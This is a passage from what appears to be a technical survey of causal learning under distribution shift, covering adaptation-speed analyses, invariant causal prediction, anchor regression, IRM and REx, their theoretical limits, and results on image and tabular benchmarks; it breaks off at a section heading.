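When the change is to the cause, the distance supports the original prediction. Le Priol and colleagues proved that the reverse model's squared distance is at least $N$ times the causal model's. The parameters here are log-probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives

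$$\log P(a \mid b) = \log P(a) + \log P(b \mid a) + \text{a constant for each } b.$$

Any change in $\log P(a)$ therefore appears in full in each of the $N$ rows of the reverse table. In the rain and umbrella example, a wet season adds 1.79 to the log-odds of rain, and the same amount to the log-odds of rain given an open umbrella and given none. The reverse model has to make that change twice and also update its table for umbrellas, so its squared distance is 2.6 times as large.

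The result is different when the change is to the effect. Le Priol and colleagues consider a hard intervention that gives $B$ a new distribution unrelated to $A$. If $s_B^*$ is the vector of log-probabilities for this new distribution, shifted to have mean zero, then

$$\delta_{\text{causal}} - \delta_{\text{reverse}} = (N-1)\big(\lVert s_B^* - c\rVert^2 - R^2\big),$$

where each $\delta$ is a squared distance, and the point $c$ (not the step-size constant above) and the radius $R$ depend only on the original distribution. The causal model starts closer to its optimum only if the new distribution of $B$ lies within a distance $R$ of $c$. Suppose that people start opening umbrellas with some fixed probability whatever the weather. Working through the formula, the causal model has the shorter distance only if that probability is between 0.39 and 0.93. If it is 0.26, so that umbrellas are exactly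 as common as before, the wrong model has the shorter distance, by 4.8 to 5.9.

Le Priol and colleagues then ran both models with $N = 20$ on 100 "dense" and 100 "sparse" random starting distributions. For the dense ones, they drew each row of the table for $B$ given $A$ uniformly from all possible distributions, as Bengio and colleagues had done. In the sparse ones, each row puts most of its probability on a few values.

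| Starting distributions | Cause changes | Effect changes | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Causal model much faster | Reverse model faster | Causal model faster |
| Sparse | Causal model slightly faster | No consistent winner | No consistent winner |

The mixed condition averaged results over five changes to the cause and five to the effect. With dense distributions, the causal model did better on average because its advantage after a change to the cause was larger than its disadvantage after a change to the effect. With sparse distributions, changes to the effect produced errors about ten times as large as changes to the cause did, so the causal model's small advantage had little effect on the average.

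The dense type's results are less impressive because the causal direction can often be inferred before anything changes. The distribution of $B$ is an average of many random rows, so it tends to be flatter than the distribution of $A$. Le Priol and colleagues estimate that a classifier that sees only the training distribution, and makes the best possible use of this asymmetry, picks the wrong direction about 40 per cent of the time when each variable has two values but only 0.1 per cent of the time when each has ten. The method of Bengio and colleagues did not test for this asymmetry. But their main experiments used distributions in which cause and effect already looked different, and most of the causal model's advantage disappeared when Le Priol and colleagues removed the difference.

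These results are a problem for using adaptation speed as a training signal. The learner's belief about causal direction converges to whichever direction predicts better on average during adaptation, so if most changes during training are to effects, the learner could become certain of the wrong direction. This may be common in larger systems, where most variables have causes of their own and so most changes are to effects.

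Another of their experiments suggests that the sparse-change assumption does not help most when the change is as small as possible, contrary to what I would expect. When they changed a single row of the table for $B$ given $A$, so that $B$ responded differently to just one value of $A$, the causal model had no significant advantage. By their count, it had 20 numbers to update and the reverse model had 420. Yet the two squared distances were on the same scale, because the large move in one row of the causal table becomes a small move in every row of the reverse table, and the squares add up to a similar total.

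The distance also depends on how the model is parametrised. For Gaussian vectors, Le Priol and colleagues proved that the causal model is at least as close as the reverse model after a change to the cause, but their proof covers only one parametrisation, which is not the one they used for training. In simulations with ten-dimensional vectors, the causal model adapted slightly faster when the cause changed, and the two models were equally fast when the effect changed. Adaptation speed therefore depends on the parametrisation and the optimiser as well as the causal graph.

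A later analysis found the same pattern with a third variable. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models*, added a sensitive variable, such as gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. Both of their models treat this variable correctly and disagree only about the direction between the other two. If only the distribution of the sensitive variable changes, the models adapt at exactly the same speed, since each has the same single table to update. The causal model was faster when the cause changed, and had a smaller lead when the cause and the sensitive variable changed together. When the effect changed, the reverse model was usually faster. (The last line of their proof for this case has an inequality the wrong way round, but the formula above it agrees with the result they state.)

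Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with starting distributions based on coloured images of digits and on the Adult dataset of personal records. But they simulated all the changes, so the results aren't evidence about real shifts. The two models were closest on the Adult data, where each variable had only two values. This fits the theory, since the guaranteed advantage after a change to the cause is then only a factor of two.

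### Graphs with 10 and 20 variables

With more variables, a model can be wrong in more ways than having one arrow backwards. Scherrer and colleagues generated artificial data from graphs of 10 and 20 variables and used one small neural network per variable, which predicts that variable from some or all of the others. Each test environment had a hard intervention that set one variable at random. They kept the architecture the same and compared six training schemes:

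| Scheme | Inputs to each network | Source of the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All other variables | None |
| Meta-learning | All other variables | None, but training rewards fast adaptation |
| Causal | Direct causes | True graph |
| Anti-causal | Direct effects | True graph |
| Skeleton | Direct causes and direct effects | True graph |
| Learned causal | Estimated direct causes | Inferred from data with interventions |

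The first test was zero-shot, after the networks had trained on between 100 and 2,000 examples. When training data were scarce, the schemes with a causal structure had a lower average error than the two that used all the variables. The gap was wider for sparse graphs than for dense ones, and wider for 20 variables than for 10. It shrank as the training set grew. The scheme that learned the graph needed more data than the one that was given the graph, but it caught up when it had enough examples.

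However, the skeleton scheme had the best average score, ahead of the causal scheme. It uses each variable's effects as well as its causes. An effect is usually a good clue to its cause, and it becomes misleading only if the intervention targets that effect, which most interventions don't.

Scherrer and colleagues then broke down the average score, using sparse graphs of 20 variables and 1,000 training examples, where all six schemes performed similarly overall. The non-causal schemes sometimes failed catastrophically at predicting the direct causes of the variable set by the intervention, because they still used that variable as a clue. The causal schemes didn't have this problem. But the non-causal schemes were better at predicting the intervened variable itself and the variables with no causes. A causal model has no useful inputs for predicting these variables and must rely on how common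 each value was in training, while the other models can still use the variables' effects. The best scheme therefore depends on whether occasional very large errors matter more than slightly larger typical errors.

In the few-shot test, models trained on 1,000 examples were fine-tuned on small samples from the new distribution. The four structured schemes adapted considerably faster than the two that used all the variables, which overfitted badly when they had about ten new examples or fewer, sometimes after a single gradient step. Meta-learning made the network for the intervened variable adapt faster than ordinary training did, but it didn't prevent the overfitting.

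The causal schemes adapted only slightly faster than the other structured ones. This suggests that much of the gain came from giving each network few inputs, which reduces overfitting, and that giving it the right inputs added less. The experiment therefore supports using a sparse graph at least as much as it supports using the correct causal direction.

Scherrer and colleagues also found that updates in the causal models were concentrated in the network for the intervened variable. With enough training data and enough new examples, updating all the networks gave nearly the same result as updating only that one, as the zero-gradient result implies. But that result is about the *expected* gradient. With only a handful of examples, the networks for unchanged mechanisms also get random gradients, and following them makes those networks worse. Scherrer and colleagues reduced this problem either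 by updating only the affected network or by scaling each network's update by how poorly it fitted the new data. Scaling worked particularly well when the original training set was small.

### Locating the change

The objection of Le Priol and colleagues applies to a learner that runs gradient descent on all its parameters. A learner that can identify which parts have changed and keep the rest fixed has fewer parameters to estimate, so the number of changed parts does matter for it. Recent theory mostly concerns learners of this second kind.

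Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, study a learner with a large sample from an old environment and a small one from the new. Some of the mechanisms that lead to the target have a match in the old environment and others don't. If the learner knows both causal graphs and which mechanisms match, its error beyond the best possible is at most of order

$$C_1\,\frac{k_{\text{matched}}}{n_{\text{old}}} \;+\; C_2\,\frac{k_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}}},$$

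where each $k$ counts mechanisms, each $n$ counts examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on such things as the number of values per variable. The old sample is large, so the first term is small. The second grows in proportion to the number of mechanisms that need relearning. If one mechanism in ten is new, it is a tenth of what it would be if all ten were. This is close to what Goyal and Bengio's argument needs, although it assumes discrete variables and no hidden confounders.

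Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also allow the learner to reuse a mechanism with different inputs. In one example, the target is $X_1 - X_2$ plus noise in the old environment and $X_3 - X_2$ plus the same kind of noise in the new one. The distribution of the target given any subset of the inputs differs between the two environments, so a method that looks for a stable relation would find none. But the subtraction carries over, so the learner only has to find out which input to subtract from which.

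A learner that isn't given the graphs or the matches can try every possibility and keep whichever predicts best on held-out examples from the new environment. In simulations with ten-valued variables, this did as well as a learner given both after about 5 new examples with data on the intermediate steps, and after about 15 without it. The theoretical guarantee is much too loose to explain this success. Ignoring constants, it bounds the extra error at about 21 with five examples, while guessing uniformly among the ten values gives a total error of only 2.3 on the same scale.

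The advantage disappeared when the last mechanism had no counterpart in the old environment. In that case, the search did no better than training on the new examples alone, and pooling the old and new data was clearly worse. In a harder test, the new task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the old environment contained only simpler operations such as maximum or remainder. The search nearly matched full knowledge after about 20 examples, while a model trained only on the new task was still slightly behind after 1,000.

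Models that infer a cause from its effects, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, can also adapt with few labels. Ha and Chen (2025) study linear models of this kind in *When few labeled target data suffice*. With data from the new environment alone, the worst-case error is at least of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of labelled examples. If the change has only $r$ dimensions, methods that also use old data can reduce this to about $r/n$. With 1,000 inputs and a five-dimensional change, that would mean roughly 200 times fewer labels.

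The methods use the plentiful data to find where the correction must lie. In an example with three inputs whose averages shift, Ha and Chen show that the difference between a suitable starting rule and the best new rule lies along a single line. The learner can find this line from the old data and unlabelled new data, so it has to estimate only one number from the few labels instead of three.

A low-dimensional change isn't the same as a change to few mechanisms. Ha and Chen mention lighting and scanner effects, which can alter many inputs at once in a coordinated way. They need a different method for each of the three kinds of change they consider. When the kind of change is unknown, they fine-tune from several starting points and select the best result using a small set of labelled examples.

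A simpler way to locate a change is to check each mechanism separately. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, on moving to a new environment, records how often each mechanism's predictions are wrong. It re-estimates the mechanisms whose error rate exceeds a threshold and keeps the others. These checks take data too. Suppose one of 100 mechanisms has changed, and its predictions are now wrong 50 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the unchanged ones. With a threshold of 30 per cent and 5 checks of each mechanism, the agent would wrongly flag about eight unchanged mechanisms on average and have a 19 per cent chance of missing the changed one. After 20 checks of each, it would wrongly flag about one, and the chance of a miss would be 2 per cent. But 20 examples would take up roughly the whole period in which the causal model's advantage was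 largest in the experiment by Bengio and colleagues.

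## Predicting from causes without new data

A learner with no examples from the new distribution can still rely on a rule that predicts the target from its direct causes, as long as the shift does not change the mechanism that produces the target from those causes.

This condition differs from sparse change because it requires the target's mechanism to stay the same but allows every other mechanism to change at once. If a shift changes $k$ out of 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, the target's mechanism stays unchanged with probability $1 - k/20$, which is 95 per cent for one change and 50 per cent for ten. Sparse change therefore makes the condition likely to hold, but a single change to the target's mechanism violates it.

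Suppose that hospitals want to predict the severity of a lung disease, $Y$. They know each patient's exposure to dust, $X_1$, which causes the disease, and the result of a blood test, $X_2$, which responds to it:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2 + t.$$

All the noise is Gaussian with mean 0, and $N_Y$ and $N_2$ have variance 1. The number $t$ is the error of the hospital's testing machine. The training data come from two hospitals. In the first, the machine reads 1 too high and exposure has variance 1. In the second, the machine reads 1 too low and exposure has variance 4.

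### Using stability to find the causes

A learner that doesn't know which inputs are causes can look for a rule that stays the same across environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that for some set of inputs $S^*$, the same linear rule holds in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

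where $\gamma^*$ is non-zero only for inputs in $S^*$, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution everywhere. They prove that the target's direct causes form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on other variables. The procedure tests every subset of the inputs, and returns the inputs that appear in all the subsets it fails to reject.

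With plenty of data from the two hospitals, the tests would come out as follows:

| Inputs used | First hospital | Second hospital | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $Y$ has variance 2 | $Y$ has variance 5 | No |
| $X_2$ | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.83 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 - \tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 + \tfrac12$ | No |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$, with error variance 1 | $X_1$, with error variance 1 | Yes |

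The procedure therefore returns $X_1$. If exposure had the same variance in both hospitals, the distribution of $Y$ would also be the same, so the empty set would pass the test and the procedure would return nothing. It also returns nothing if there is only one environment.

If each test has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every input the procedure returns belongs to $S^*$. This is because the procedure keeps $S^*$ at least 95 per cent of the time, and when it does, the inputs common to all surviving subsets must lie inside $S^*$. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied clearly more in the knockout samples than in the others, but Peters and colleagues found no significant difference once they took account of the activity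 of a second gene.

The main drawbacks are that the procedure can miss real causes and that the number of subsets doubles with each added input, passing a million at 20 inputs. The procedure also requires inputs that are themselves causal variables, so it can't be applied directly to pixels.

### A guarantee for the worst case

Once a learner has the causes, it can limit its error under very large shifts. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution that interventions on the inputs could produce, however strong they are, while the target's mechanism stays the same. In a linear causal model, the causal coefficients are the solution to a minimax problem, which means that they make the worst-case error as small as possible:

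$$b_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_b \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big].$$

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues describe this in *Anchor regression* (2018) as a direct consequence of the invariance of causal models. In the hospital example, as in the earlier three-variable chain, only the rule with a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect has bounded error.

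Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that, in practice, this result requires the inputs to include all of the target's direct causes, the target's mechanism to be the same in the new environment, and the shift to consist of interventions on the inputs. A hidden confounder can also break the guarantee.

If the target's own mechanism changes, the causal rule can be a particularly bad choice. Suppose a more aggressive form of the disease raises severity by 2 at every level of exposure, and the new hospital's machine is accurate. The causal rule's mean squared error rises from 1 to 5. A rule that gives exposure a weight of ⅔ and the blood test a weight of ⅓ has an error of 2.3, because the test responds to the extra severity.

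### Mild and strong shifts

The minimax result is about the worst case, and most shifts are much milder. A rule with weight $1-w$ on exposure and $w$ on the blood test has a mean squared error of

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + w^2t^2.$$

ERM on the pooled data from the two hospitals gives $w = \tfrac13$. The table compares its error in a new hospital with those of the causal rule ($w = 0$) and a compromise ($w = \tfrac16$).

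| Machine error $t$ | ERM, $w = \tfrac13$ | Compromise, $w = \tfrac16$ | Causal, $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 3.50 | 1.00 |

The causal rule beats ERM only if the machine's error is more than twice as large as in training. Because the formula depends on $t^2$, ERM does better on average over many new hospitals if the mean of $t^2$ is below 4. The right choice therefore depends on how large the learner expects future shifts to be, so knowing the causal graph isn't enough to make it. In similar simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

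Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, chooses a compromise systematically. It needs an "anchor" $A$, an observed variable that influences the system but isn't influenced by it, such as the hospital or the year. The method splits each prediction error into the part that is linearly predictable from the anchor and the part that isn't, and gives the first part a weight of $\gamma$:

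$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big].$$

Here $P_A$ projects onto the anchor and $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves its argument unchanged. With $\gamma = 1$ the method is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals. In the example, the objective reduces to $(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2$, so the best weight on the blood test is $w = 1/(2+\gamma)$. This weight is ⅓ when $\gamma = 1$ and ⅙ when $\gamma = 4$, and it approaches the causal answer of 0 as $\gamma$ grows.

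Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalised training error equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. Roughly, the set contains shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strong as those in training, so the compromise in the table is the best possible rule if $t$ can be anything between −2 and 2. The user still has to choose $\gamma$, which means guessing how strong future shifts will be.

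Anchor regression protects only against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. If both hospitals had used the same machine, no value of $\gamma$ would have protected against a bad machine. Unlike invariant causal prediction, anchor regression allows the anchor to influence the target directly. When the anchor does so, the method can't identify the causal coefficients, but it still protects against larger shifts of the same kind, including shifts in the target.

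### Training environments instead of known causes

Images and other raw data don't come with a list of causal variables. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this case. The learner trains a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a final rule $\beta$ that predicts the target from those features. The same final rule must be optimal in every training environment. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and there are $E$ environments, the problem is

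$$\min_{\Phi,\,\beta} \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi, \beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \in \arg\min_{b} R^e(\Phi, b) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint is meant to exclude features that lack a stable relation to the target, because they will need different weights in different environments. In the hospital example, the best rule that uses the blood test needs a different constant in each hospital, while the best rule that uses exposure alone is the same in both. The training data must record which hospital each patient came from, but it doesn't have to identify exposure as a cause.

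This constrained problem is very hard to solve, so in practice the learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi, \beta) + \lambda \,\lVert \nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi, \beta) \rVert^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures how much a small change in the final rule would reduce the loss in one environment. It is zero if the rule is optimal there, so the penalty is large when the best rule differs between environments.

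Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, REx, encourages the predictor to have the same loss in every environment. The version that they found most effective minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R^1, \dots, R^E),$$

where $\beta$ is now a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Another version shows where "extrapolation" comes from. Suppose that a predictor has a loss of 0.2 in one environment and 0.3 in another. Preparing for mixtures of the two means preparing for a loss of at most 0.3. Krueger and colleagues also prepare for environments in which the difference is exaggerated, so that the loss might reach 0.4 or more. A predictor whose losses are equal has nothing to fear from this kind of exaggeration, even if its average loss in training is higher.

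They prove that, in a linear model, a predictor with equal losses across environments must use the causal coefficients if the environments include three different interventions on each input. Two can be too few, as in the hospital example, where the error depends on $t^2$ and so is the same for a machine that reads 1 too high as for one that reads 1 too low. ERM therefore has the same error in both hospitals, the penalty is zero, and REx gives the blood test the same weight as ERM does, ⅓. With a third hospital whose machine is accurate, the errors would differ and the penalty would no longer be zero.

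The theorem also assumes that the causes are among the inputs and that the target is equally noisy everywhere. When the noise differs, REx can favour the wrong rule. In the earlier chain from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the target's noise differs between the two training environments, so the causal rule has losses of 10 and 20, while the ERM rule has losses of about 0.92 and 0.96. The REx penalty is therefore far larger for the causal rule. IRM doesn't have this weakness, because the best rule for predicting the target from its cause is the same in both environments, however noisy the target is.

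REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift. If the relation between the full input and the target is the same in every environment, the IRM constraint does not favour one representation over another, and Krueger and colleagues expect IRM to do no better than ERM. REx still pushes a model of limited capacity to improve in the environments where it does worst.

### How many environments IRM needs

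*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) tests the reasoning behind IRM on a simple model of classification. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, invariant features that relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features whose relation to the label varies. All the features are Gaussian given the label, and the learner sees only some function of them. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so any failure is due to the objective and not to a small sample.

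When that function is linear, whether IRM works depends on whether the number of environments, $E$, exceeds the number of environmental features, $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, any useful rule that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only the invariant features, barring coincidences. If $E \le d_e$, some rule that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant rule, so even an exact solution to the IRM problem is the wrong rule.

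For example, suppose two environmental features, each with variance 1, average $(2, 1)$ times the label in one environment and $(1, 2)$ times the label in another. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both. A rule that uses the sum satisfies the IRM constraint and is right 98 per cent of the time. If the only invariant feature has an average equal to the label, also with variance 1, the invariant rule is right 84 per cent of the time. In a new environment where the environmental features average $(-1, -2)$ times the label, the rule based on the sum would be right less than 2 per cent of the time.

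A third training environment would usually remove the coincidence. In general, a misleading combination must satisfy one equation per environment and has one free weight per environmental feature, so it exists until the environments outnumber the features. Ruling it out with 100 environmental features would require 101 environments. Images probably have many more such features, and few datasets have close to 101 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues gave conditions under which a linear invariant rule extends to all environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that these require even more environments.

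With non-linear functions, adding training environments may not help unless they roughly cover the range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, this predictor could differ from the invariant rule on fewer than one in ten trillion training examples, so its IRM penalty would be almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it would match ERM on nearly every example. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reversed strongly enough, the predictor would nearly always be wrong.

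This theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. The construction is rather artificial, and ordinary networks might well learn a smoother solution. But the network or the training procedure would have to favour that solution, since the IRM objective barely distinguishes this predictor from the right one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and several similar objectives.

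Later methods try to repair the objective. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, point out that a representation that captures only some of the causes may look invariant in training and then fail when a missing cause shifts. They therefore train a second representation to capture whatever is specific to each environment. The two representations must together contain all the information about the target and be independent of each other given the target. They prove that, under their assumed causal graph, these requirements and invariance together recover all the causes and nothing else. They acknowledge that the method can confuse causes with effects if the effects also predict the target in the same way in every training environment. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another objective, which came close to the ideal predictor's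 test error on two synthetic tasks where IRM had mixed results.

### Rules that use few features

All of these methods for raw data need several training environments. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues needs only one, but it requires that the learner already have suitable features. Let $f$ be the true rule, which uses at most $k$ out of $n$ features, and let $h$ be any rule that also uses at most $k$ features and fits the training data perfectly. Let $A$ contain every feature that either rule uses. With high probability, $h$ has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on $A$, provided that the number of training examples is at least of order

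$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $d$ measures how rich the set of possible rules is once the learner has fixed which $k$ features to use. Searching through many irrelevant features is cheap. Going from a thousand candidate features to a million only doubles the term $k \log n$.

The result holds because neither rule depends on anything outside $A$. The probability that they disagree therefore depends only on the distribution of the features in $A$. If that distribution is the same in training and testing, so is the probability of disagreement.

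A learned rule can fail even when the truly relevant features keep their distribution. Suppose the label always equals $x_1$, and a second feature, $x_2$, is 0 throughout training. The rule "answer $x_1$ if $x_2 = 0$, and the opposite otherwise" fits the training data perfectly, but it is always wrong if $x_2$ is 1 throughout testing. A practitioner can see which features the learned rule uses but may not know which ones the true rule uses, and so can check only part of the condition.

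The training and test distributions don't have to match exactly. Suppose any event involving the features in $A$ that has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ in testing was at least $r$ times as likely in training as in testing. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as $1/r$. If some common test cases were only a tenth as likely in training, the learner needs about ten times as much data.

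Aaronson and colleagues also cover the case where no rule is perfect. The error bound becomes $(\text{opt} + \lambda)/r + \epsilon$, where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest possible training error and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule can achieve. This bound can be loose. If the best rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time in training and 7 per cent in testing, and $r$ is one half, the bound is 34 per cent plus $\epsilon$. Under a severe concept shift, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is almost uninformative.

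Unlike the causal minimax result, this guarantee allows a sparse rule to use an effect of the target, provided that the features in $A$ keep roughly the same joint distribution. But it doesn't hold if a cause moves outside its training range. The minimax result excludes effects but allows causes to take any value, because it assumes a linear relationship, which fixes the relationship at unobserved values. Knowing that a feature is a cause doesn't determine how a flexible network should extrapolate from it.

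Both guarantees also depend on the choice of variables. Aaronson and colleagues partly relax this dependence with a second theorem, which covers rules that depend on a few unknown directions in the feature space instead of a few named features. For the broad class of such rules that they analyse, their bound on the data needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$. In their test on US census data, a model trained on data from California was most accurate in Texas when it used about 100 of 711 columns. They call this an association because they couldn't check whether the theorem's condition held.

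### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask what any method must achieve to succeed in unseen environments. In their model, causal factors determine the distribution of the target, and causal and environmental factors together produce each input. They assume that the input contains all the information about the causal factors that is relevant to the target, and that the training environments together include every value of the causal factors. They define success as finding a rule that is optimal in every possible environment.

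| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| The rule is optimal in every training environment | Necessary |
| The representation keeps all the information that the input contains about the invariant features | Necessary |
| The rule is optimal in training, and its representation depends only on the causal factors | Sufficient |
| The rule is optimal in training, and the training environments cover every combination of causal and environmental factors | Sufficient |
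| The rule is optimal in training, and stays optimal under every transformation that leaves the invariant features unchanged | Sufficient |

With a limited number of environments, a learner can't verify any of the sufficient conditions. Covering every combination is particularly demanding, because with ten two-valued environmental factors, the training data must include 1,024 combinations for each value of the causal factors.

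Vuong and colleagues argue that most methods push towards one of the sufficient conditions and can violate a necessary one as a result. For example, a strong penalty on features that vary between environments may also remove information about the causal factors, which no later step can recover. They argue that this is why such methods don't consistently beat ERM in benchmarks.

Their model leaves out the trade-off between mild and strong shifts because none of its inputs are effects of the target. Once the causal factors are known, the environmental factors add no information about the target, so a rule that ignores them loses no accuracy. In the hospital example, however, the blood test adds information about severity even when exposure is known, and the best way to use it differs between the two hospitals. No single rule is optimal in both, so success in the sense of Vuong and colleagues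 is impossible, and the learner has to decide how large a shift to prepare for.

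## Tests on real data

In the hospital example, the causal rule beat ordinary training only if the testing machine's error was more than twice as large as in training. Researchers have tried to find out whether real shifts are that strong by using benchmarks, collections of datasets whose training and test environments differ in ways that occur in practice, such as a change of region, camera or insurance scheme.

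### Image benchmarks

By 2020, many papers had proposed methods for generalising to new environments, and they usually reported an improvement over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods under equal conditions on seven image datasets. In their test suite, DomainBed, no method systematically beat well-tuned ERM, including IRM and REx. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

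Tuning can bias an evaluation. Most methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and a researcher who picks the settings that do best in the test environment is using data that a zero-shot learner wouldn't have. Suppose a new method and ERM both average 80 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of one point between settings. The best of 20 settings for the new method would score nearly 82 per cent on average, so the method would look almost two points better than an ERM model trained only once.

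Some methods have since pulled ahead of ERM. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A learner trains on three of these styles and then classifies pictures in the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these accuracies, in per cent, for each test style:

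| Method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.9 | 86.2 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| IRM | 95.8 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| CORAL | 95.1 | 85.2 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| Fishr | 97.7 | 87.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| GMoE | 98.9 | 89.9 | 83.7 | 76.7 | 87.3 |

IRM did no better than ERM on any style and was six points worse on sketches. CORAL, which makes the features' statistics similar across environments, roughly tied with ERM. Fishr, which is also an invariance method, penalises differences in gradient variance between environments and gained 1.7 points. GMoE, which sends parts of an image to different sub-networks, had the highest average but did no better than ERM on sketches. The network and its pretraining also affect the average, so a higher average doesn't necessarily reflect a better training objective.

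Some results for causal methods are positive. Salaudeen and Koyejo's method tries to separate the causes of the target from everything specific to one environment. On real datasets, its average accuracy was only competitive, but it had the best accuracy in the worst environment. The theory predicts this kind of advantage, because the minimax result is about the worst case.

For tabular data, the corresponding benchmark is TableShift, which Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They too found that specialised methods did not reliably beat ordinary ones. IRM, REx and similar methods reduced the drop in accuracy between environments only by being less accurate in the training environments. A small drop is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, since a model that has learned nothing may also show one.

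### Sixteen tasks with named features

An image benchmark can show that a method for finding causes doesn't help, but not whether the causes would have helped if the method had found them. Tables allow a more direct test, because each column is a variable that people can name and reason about. Nastl and Hardt had people choose the causes for 16 tasks, 14 from TableShift and two they added on healthcare use and poverty. Each task is to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

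They sorted each task's features using published research and, for intensive care data, advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse effect is hard to argue for. The *arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. A feature is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse effect is hard to argue for.

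In the diabetes task, the four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal set adds 13 others, including weight, diet, exercise and alcohol. These influence the risk of diabetes, but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance. Insurance is included because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured. The state and survey year fit none of these categories.

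Three of the tasks give an idea of the scale:

| | Income | Diabetes | Hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this worker earn at least \$56,000? | Does this person have a diabetes diagnosis? | Will this intensive care patient die in hospital? |
| Training environments | Eight US regions | White respondents | Patients not on Medicare |
| Test environment | New England | All other racial groups | Patients on Medicare |
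| People or patients | 1,664,500 | 1,444,176 | 23,944 |
| All features | 23 | 25 | 7,491 |
| Arguably causal | 15 | 17 | 1,445 |
| Causal | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Anti-causal | 3 | 6 | None |
| Drop in accuracy for a constant answer | 7.7 points | 4.7 points | 3.9 points |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained tree-based models, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness, 12 methods in all. For the eight tasks (half of the total) that had at least two training environments with enough data, they added IRM, REx and other methods that compare environments, bringing the number to 23. They gave each method 50 tuning trials and chose its settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

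### What happened to the causal features

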